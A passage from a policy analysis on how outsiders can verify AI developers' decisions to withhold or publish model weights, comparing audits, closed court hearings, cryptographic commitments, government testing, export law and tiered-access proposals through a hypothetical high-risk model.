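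In 2028, an Illinois auditor with access to internal records could investigate a company's claim that it withheld a model because of its hacking ability. The auditor could confirm that staff ran the tests, that they tested the same version the company is withholding, and that the leadership saw the results before deciding. Emails from the same week about sales or competitors would also be worth reading.

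An auditor would struggle to say whether a decision to withhold a model was right, because the laboratories' frameworks set no test for withholding one. Legislators could fix this with a simple rule requiring a company that cites danger to record what the danger is, what evidence supports it and what would change the decision. An auditor could then check the company's conduct against that record.

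Annual audits are also slow. A company could publish a model's weights in February, and the auditor might not examine that decision until the following winter.

### Judges behind closed doors

A judge has more power than any current AI policy panel or auditor to make both sides produce evidence. American courts already have ways to handle secrets. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge in a criminal case can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government, but since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government on important new questions.

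In a dispute over an AI model, a judge might read the test results in private while a lawyer and an expert, both with security clearances, argue for the developer. The expert matters because lawyers alone could not have disputed the government's physics in the *Progressive* case.

When a court hears a case in secret, the public has little reason to trust the ruling. The court could at least publish which test it applied, who won and how long the order lasts. Courts also can't start cases themselves, so if a company and the government both prefer to keep a model secret, nobody is likely to sue.

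### A fingerprint of the secret

A laboratory can prove later what it knew earlier by using a cryptographic method called a commitment. It runs a document through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string or find another document that gives the same string. The laboratory can publish the string today and the document next year, and anyone can check that the text hasn't changed in between.

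Anthropic used commitments when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. More than 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company could not describe them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published fingerprints of several hidden findings and promised to reveal each finding within 135 days of reporting it to the people responsible for the software.

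The company later turned this into a public ledger, which listed 7,349 fingerprints by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). An entry starts as a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has reported the flaw, and names the software and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then download the original text, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the ledger.

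The figures on the same page give a sense of how much checking had happened:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which strongly supports the claim that Mythos and related models find real flaws. But Anthropic hired the firms, and 3,225 of the reported findings went to maintainers without the firms checking them.

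Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* criticised the scheme about three weeks after the ledger opened. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. He noted that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed, that 168 more would reach it within a month, and that the disclosure policy gave conflicting accounts of when the deadline fell. Anthropic has since revealed many more findings, including one he had noticed was missing. He was right to press the point, because a commitment is worthless unless its maker eventually opens it.

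Commitments have other weaknesses. Anthropic's dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint, as the company says on the page. Outsiders can be sure only of the date when somebody else saved a copy. A dishonest company could also commit to a hundred predictions and reveal only the ten that came true. Anthropic partly guards against this by never deleting a fingerprint, under the rules in its *About this dashboard* (2026), so readers can count the entries it has withdrawn. A very short secret is also easy to guess. If a laboratory committed only to the word "High" or "Critical", anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which matched, so the laboratory would need to add random text first.

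The fingerprint shows only that a document existed, not that it is true. Commitments are best for checking motive. A laboratory that withholds a model could write down its test results and reasons that day, publish the fingerprint somewhere it does not control, and set a date for releasing the document. Readers would later know whether the evidence of danger came before the decision or whether the company wrote it up after people started asking.

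### Secrets with an end date

An expiry date makes such promises harder to forget. Officials who classify ordinary US government secrets must set an end date, usually no more than 25 years away. Twenty-five years is far too long for an AI model, because open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months. Six months or a year would make more sense for a training method or a test result.

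An expiry date on secrecy is weak if the secrecy can be renewed repeatedly, as patent secrecy orders can. Making each renewal harder than the last would help. The first could require new evidence, and later ones an outside reviewer's agreement. For model weights, the expiry date should force a new decision and never trigger automatic release, because a release could not be undone if the reviewer were a week late.

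### How the methods compare

| Method | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Good, if officials don't steer it | High | Months | Moderate, and grows with the panel |
| Tiered access | Depends on who funds the gatekeeper | High, since specialists can repeat the work | Depends on the committee | Grows with every user it admits |
| Government testing | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | High, with access to state secrets | Days to weeks | Low in classified settings |
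| Disclosure and audit | Moderate, if the company pays the auditor | Mixed | Up to a year or more | Low |
| Closed hearing | High | Low without appointed experts | Days for a temporary order, months for a ruling | Low |
| Commitment | Needs no trusted checker once the document is open | None until then | Instant to make, slow to pay off | Almost none |

Some of these ratings are guesses, particularly those for tiered access, where nobody has published enough to judge. The methods check different things, so a laboratory could sensibly use several. A government tester can confirm that a model is dangerous, while an auditor can find out whether the laboratory withheld it for that reason.

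### Checking before the weights go out

Outsiders need to finish checking a decision to publish weights before the upload. Annual audits, expiry dates and commitments all come too late by themselves. An expert panel could do this check, but the H5N1 board took about half a year to reach its final answer, and few developers would voluntarily wait that long. Tiered access would let outside researchers test the weights, but any recipient could leak them, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

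Government testing is the most promising of the methods. The US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, so it is practical even for a foreign open model. Testers would first need to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) recommends testing how each kind of access changes a model's capabilities before making any irreversible decision. It also suggests that developers consider offering fine-tuning as a hosted service. Outsiders could then try to make the model dangerous while the developer could still switch it off.

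The developer can also give the testers a fingerprint of the weights and publish it, so that anyone who later downloads the model can confirm that it is the file the testers examined. Otherwise, the developer could submit a weaker version for testing and release a stronger one.

Secrecy about test results is also much harder to justify when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can repeat the tests. A laboratory that withholds its model may have a good reason to hide the results. But a developer that considers the results too dangerous to publish has the same reason not to release the weights.

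Testers still need notice and someone with the power to act on a bad result. The United States provides little of either for open-weight models, since its voluntary federal review reportedly exempts American open models. A short mandatory delay, which a judge could extend, would give testers time to finish. The judge could see the evidence in private, and the developer would know when the delay would end.

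## One release judged under the three systems

Suppose an American company wants to post the weights of its new model on a public website. It trained the model with 2×10^26 operations, twice the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule and twenty times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The company, its test results and the secrecy statute considered below are hypothetical, but the other rules are real.

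With its refusals removed, the model broke into a simulated hospital network in eight of ten attempts. The best foreign open model, which is about six months behind, succeeded in one of ten.

The biology result is unclear. The company asked 80 volunteers to carry out a harmless version of a difficult laboratory step. Of the 40 who used the model, 14 succeeded, compared with 10 of the 40 who used other tools available today. The model seems to have raised the success rate by ten percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a ten-point decrease to a thirty-point increase.

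### The company decides

California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose most of its contents. This example assumes that the company has copied OpenAI's.

The company's safety committee looks at hacking first. The model counts as High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The committee could reasonably say that it does, because a criminal could run many copies against badly defended hospitals, or that it doesn't, because nobody was defending the simulated network. If the model counts as High, the company needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It cannot monitor or cut off strangers who run published weights, so it should then withhold the weights.

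OpenAI's framework has a test for novices that compares the model with the tools of 2021. The biology study compared it with today's tools, so the results don't show how the model would do on that test. Volunteers with only the older tools might have done worse, which would make the model look more dangerous. A committee that wants to publish could cite the study as it stands, but a careful committee would repeat it with more people and the 2021 tools as the baseline.

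The decision might take about a month, judging by the time between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the launch. Repeating the biology study would probably take longer. Employees can report a suspected breach of the framework, but no outsider can appeal the decision.

If the committee publishes by mistake, attackers get a strong hacking tool about six months early, and any hidden biological ability can never be withdrawn. If it withholds by mistake, hospitals and researchers go without a useful tool, but the company can publish the next day. This difference favours caution, though the company may not see it that way, because most of the harm from a bad release falls on other people.

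### Export law applies

Under export law, the company does not need anyone's permission. No entry on the control list now covers weights, and once anybody can download and share the file, the published exclusion takes it outside the regulations. This part of the law is fairly settled, and the results in hacking and biology make no difference to it.

The company's lawyers would mainly need to check the licence. Sharma notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. If an American company copied this clause, officials could argue that it had restricted "further dissemination". The argument would be untested, but lawyers could avoid it by dropping the clause.

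Commerce could still try to stop the release with an is-informed letter, but it might not hear about the plan in time, because the voluntary federal review reportedly exempts American open models. A letter sent after the release would be too late. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China's support for open weights takes advantage of the fact that the United States has no legal tool for regulating them once they are public.

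Commerce could send the company a letter within hours, acting alone and on evidence the company might never see. It is unclear whether Commerce may require a licence for weights that would be exempt as soon as the company posted them. The company could sue, but the obvious precedent would be a ruling on the June letter to Anthropic, and no court appears to have issued one.

Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. If a mistaken letter stayed in force that long, it would use up about a tenth of the company's six-month lead, which is annoying but bearable. Failing to send a justified letter could not be undone. A short delay is therefore the less serious mistake, provided someone can make Commerce end it.

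### A born-secret law for AI

No American statute makes AI research secret from the moment it is created, so everything about this system except the constitutional limits is an assumption. This example assumes that Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act, replaced atomic weapons with AI models that could kill many people or disable critical infrastructure, and created an office to run the system. "All data concerning" such models would be secret until the office decided that it could release the data "without undue risk".

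The weights would become secret during training, before the company had run the tests that revealed the danger. Most of its engineers would lack the clearance to hold them. The test results would be secret too, so the company couldn't freely ask an outside biologist whether its volunteer study was sound.

To publish, the company would have to ask the office to declassify the weights. Officials would probably refuse because of the hacking result. The biology result is harder to judge. If the office also copied the Energy Department's rules, new information would stay secret until somebody decided otherwise, but an official with "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy would have to leave it unclassified. A study of 80 volunteers leaves enough doubt that an official could use it to justify either decision.

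The office would have no deadline, because the Atomic Energy Act doesn't set one. An employee with clearance could challenge the secrecy and would be entitled to a reply within 60 days, about a third of the company's lead. The office would handle any appeal itself.

If the company published anyway, prosecutors could cite its own hacking test to show that it had "reason to believe" the weights would help a foreign country or hurt the United States. The penalty could be ten years in prison. If officials found out beforehand, they could seek an injunction, as they did against *The Progressive*. The First Amendment could block them, but courts have not settled how far it protects weights.

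If officials wrongly release the weights, they cannot undo the mistake any more than a careless company could. They can reverse a wrong decision to keep the weights secret, but have little reason to. Within about six months, anyone might be able to download a comparable foreign model, while the American engineers still could not discuss their own model.

### If the developer is a university

A university would almost certainly need a sponsor's computers to train a model this large, so it would first have to check whether that sponsor can veto publication. If the sponsor cannot and the team intends to publish, the fundamental research exclusion applies from the first day.

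The company has an imperfect safety committee, but a university might have nobody whose job is to assess the model, which would leave the decision to researchers who want to publish. If they noticed the biology result and kept the weights private, that would be responsible, but it would also bring the weights back under export law, which would matter if Commerce wrote a new rule or sent a letter.

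The secrecy statute would apply to the professor just as it does to the company, so she might have to exclude her foreign students once training produced something dangerous.

### If the item is a paper on a training method

Now suppose the company wants to publish only the method that made its model so good at hacking. The danger is less direct than if it released the weights, but a rich competitor or foreign government could supply everything else needed to use the method.

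The laboratories' frameworks barely cover papers, so a manager would probably decide whether to publish this one. The easiest reason to refuse would be that rivals would copy the method. Export law would exempt the paper.

The secrecy statute would probably cover the paper as soon as a researcher wrote it. But the statute would be hardest to defend in court here, because a paper is plainly speech.

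### If the foreign model is already equal

This is plausible for hacking. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

With a foreign model already available that is just as good at hacking, the company would have a good case for release if hacking were the only risk. But the foreign model may be worse at biology, so the company would have to compare the two models in each area.

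The published exclusion would apply as before, because it does not depend on how dangerous the weights are. Commerce would find a letter harder to justify. Under the secrecy statute, the weights would still start out secret, although officials could consider whether keeping something so widely available secret made the system look ridiculous.

China could also make its next models harder to get. Its October draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or papers, AsiaOne reports, so it would not affect copies of today's model. It proposes simplified licensing, not a complete exemption, for exporting open-source technology. A company that publishes because it expects Chinese developers to do so anyway should check whether China still allows them to.

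### If the government is hostile to the company

Suppose the company has criticised the president, and officials want to hurt it. The company's own framework doesn't protect it from them. It might publish early, without repeating the biology study, because Commerce can't restrict weights that are already public. The government's threat to send letters could therefore cause the hasty release it was meant to prevent.

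If the letter came first, the company would have to show retaliation without seeing the evidence against its model, which would be difficult but possible. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though that dispute had begun months earlier.

The secrecy statute would be worse, because officials could harm the company just by not answering its request, which would leave a judge no refusal to review. The company also could not publish the evidence showing that its model was no more dangerous than a competitor's.

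A friendly government is also a problem. President Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on AI testing on May 21, but he delayed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The callers may have been right that the order went too far, but smaller developers and people who would suffer from a bad release presumably had no such access.

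### The three systems compared

| System | Vagueness | Capture | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company decides | High, because the committee interprets words such as "sufficiently minimize" without a number | High, because the company profits from the decision and can amend its own rule | Low before release unless it invites testers, though anyone can test the weights afterwards |
| Export law | Low for the exclusion, since a public download is easy to recognise. High for a letter, which need not state a test others could apply | High, because a company can escape by publishing and officials can single out one company | High on whether weights are public, low on whether a letter's evidence is any good |
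| Born-secret statute | High at the edges, because "all data concerning" could cover almost anything and nobody has defined "undue risk" | High, because officials can favour or punish a company by doing nothing | Lowest, because outsiders may not see the material, the tests or the detailed guides |

Export law is the least vague of the three systems, but only because its exclusion applies regardless of danger. In this case, it clearly allows the company to publish a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

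None of the systems handles capture well, and companies' opinions on open weights tend to match their business. The letter that Nvidia's chief executive shared on July 24 warned against "premature restrictions on open models" and had 25 signatories, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. By September, Sharma counted more than 230 besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. According to Masnick (2026), the three leading closed laboratories did not sign at first, and OpenAI and Google did so only after people noticed. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick accuses it of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid whatever makes open models good.

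That is a harsh reading, and Anthropic could sincerely believe that strong open models are dangerous. But it would also gain if the government restricted free competitors. The lobbying continues, and Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that in December a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, stressing lower costs.

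### Releasing in stages as evidence improves

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer would have to show, through a safety case, that its model is safe before releasing it openly. National AI safety institutes would set the danger thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could stay open. A frontier model that crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value could go to researchers with checked credentials, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

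The hypothetical company could not yet publish under this system. It has no credible way to stop misuse of the model's hacking ability, and its biology study cannot show that the model is safe. It could open a sandbox now, give hospital security teams access, and repeat the study. It would have to be careful about sharing the weights with researchers, since one dishonest or careless recipient could make them public.

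Common thresholds would also fix an inconsistency. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry high risks from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which did better on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose, as Özcan and colleagues admit, because general benchmarks don't measure those dangers. But it still shows that one laboratory's caution achieves little when another is free to ignore it.

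The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which suits an irreversible decision, but it leaves the institutes to decide how much evidence is enough. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never become safe to open. They hope for better technical protections, such as safeguards that resist removal, encrypted weights, and methods that erase dangerous knowledge from a model. They say all of these are at an early stage, so the company should not plan its release around them.

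### Access that shrinks as danger grows

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would also use tiers, but would sort AI systems by who may access them. Models for learning would be open to everybody. Models for research and development would often require registration. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through controlled access, and nobody could publish their weights.

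A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_consequence, T_use and safety)

The hypothetical model's hacking results would probably earn it a 3 for capability. It might get another 3 for autonomy, since the paper's five-step autonomy scale pushes systems towards the top tier once they can act for long periods with delegated authority. The company could truthfully say that it meant the model for research, which alone would suggest a 2, but one rating of 3 is enough to prevent publication. This rule is sensible because an average would let several harmless ratings hide a dangerous one.

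The regulator would also ask whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If a developer hasn't shown that its model is safe, the regulator can move the model up a tier until it does.

But the formula has no term for what people can already download. Even if the foreign model matched the company's, the company's model would still be in the top tier, and defenders would lose a tool that attackers had anyway. Leaving out existing models also helps, because a series of slightly more dangerous releases could not excuse the next one. A regulator could fix the problem by asking for a separate comparison with existing models before refusing permission.

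The paper would let the regulator set the maximum acceptable risk but does not suggest a figure. It recommends that independent bodies, such as national safety institutes, certify the tiers. That would reduce capture by companies but would not prevent capture by politicians. The paper rightly acknowledges that restricting access concentrates power, that weights leak, and that developers in some countries will publish regardless.

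China may be moving towards tiers of its own. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging policy under which basic models could be released without review, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. That policy resembles the two proposals, but a government can also use a security review to protect its industry. An American version would need a statute that lets a company challenge its model's tier in court.

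### What restricting open weights would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and how it would affect digital sovereignty. The answers depend on whom the ban covers.

An American developer that has not published yet is the easiest target, because only a few people have the file. A 30-day review would use up about a sixth of the hypothetical company's lead.

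Allowing publication but controlling who downloads the weights would be much harder. Just Security's *Blanket bans software exports not solution AI arms race* argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. This is a strong objection to calling such a system "open", but a weaker one to restricting a single dangerous model, because the restriction is meant to end open access to that model.

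Foreign models are harder still to restrict. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloading them would be lawful, and notes that Congress has so far acted through government purchasing. A defence bill, for instance, required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. The administration has reportedly considered blacklisting Moonshot and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Either measure could keep a Chinese model out of many American businesses, but would do little to stop a criminal who has a copy.

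Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would instead make safer American open models a national priority. That could give foreign users a better choice than a ban would, but it would not help the hypothetical company decide what to do with a model that is already dangerous.

Restrictions also affect countries that have no part in the decision. CNAS sees Beijing's draft controls as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. If China stopped releasing its best models while the United States withheld its own, the models available to a government that relied on open releases would fall further behind each month, and its hospitals might have to face attackers with better models.
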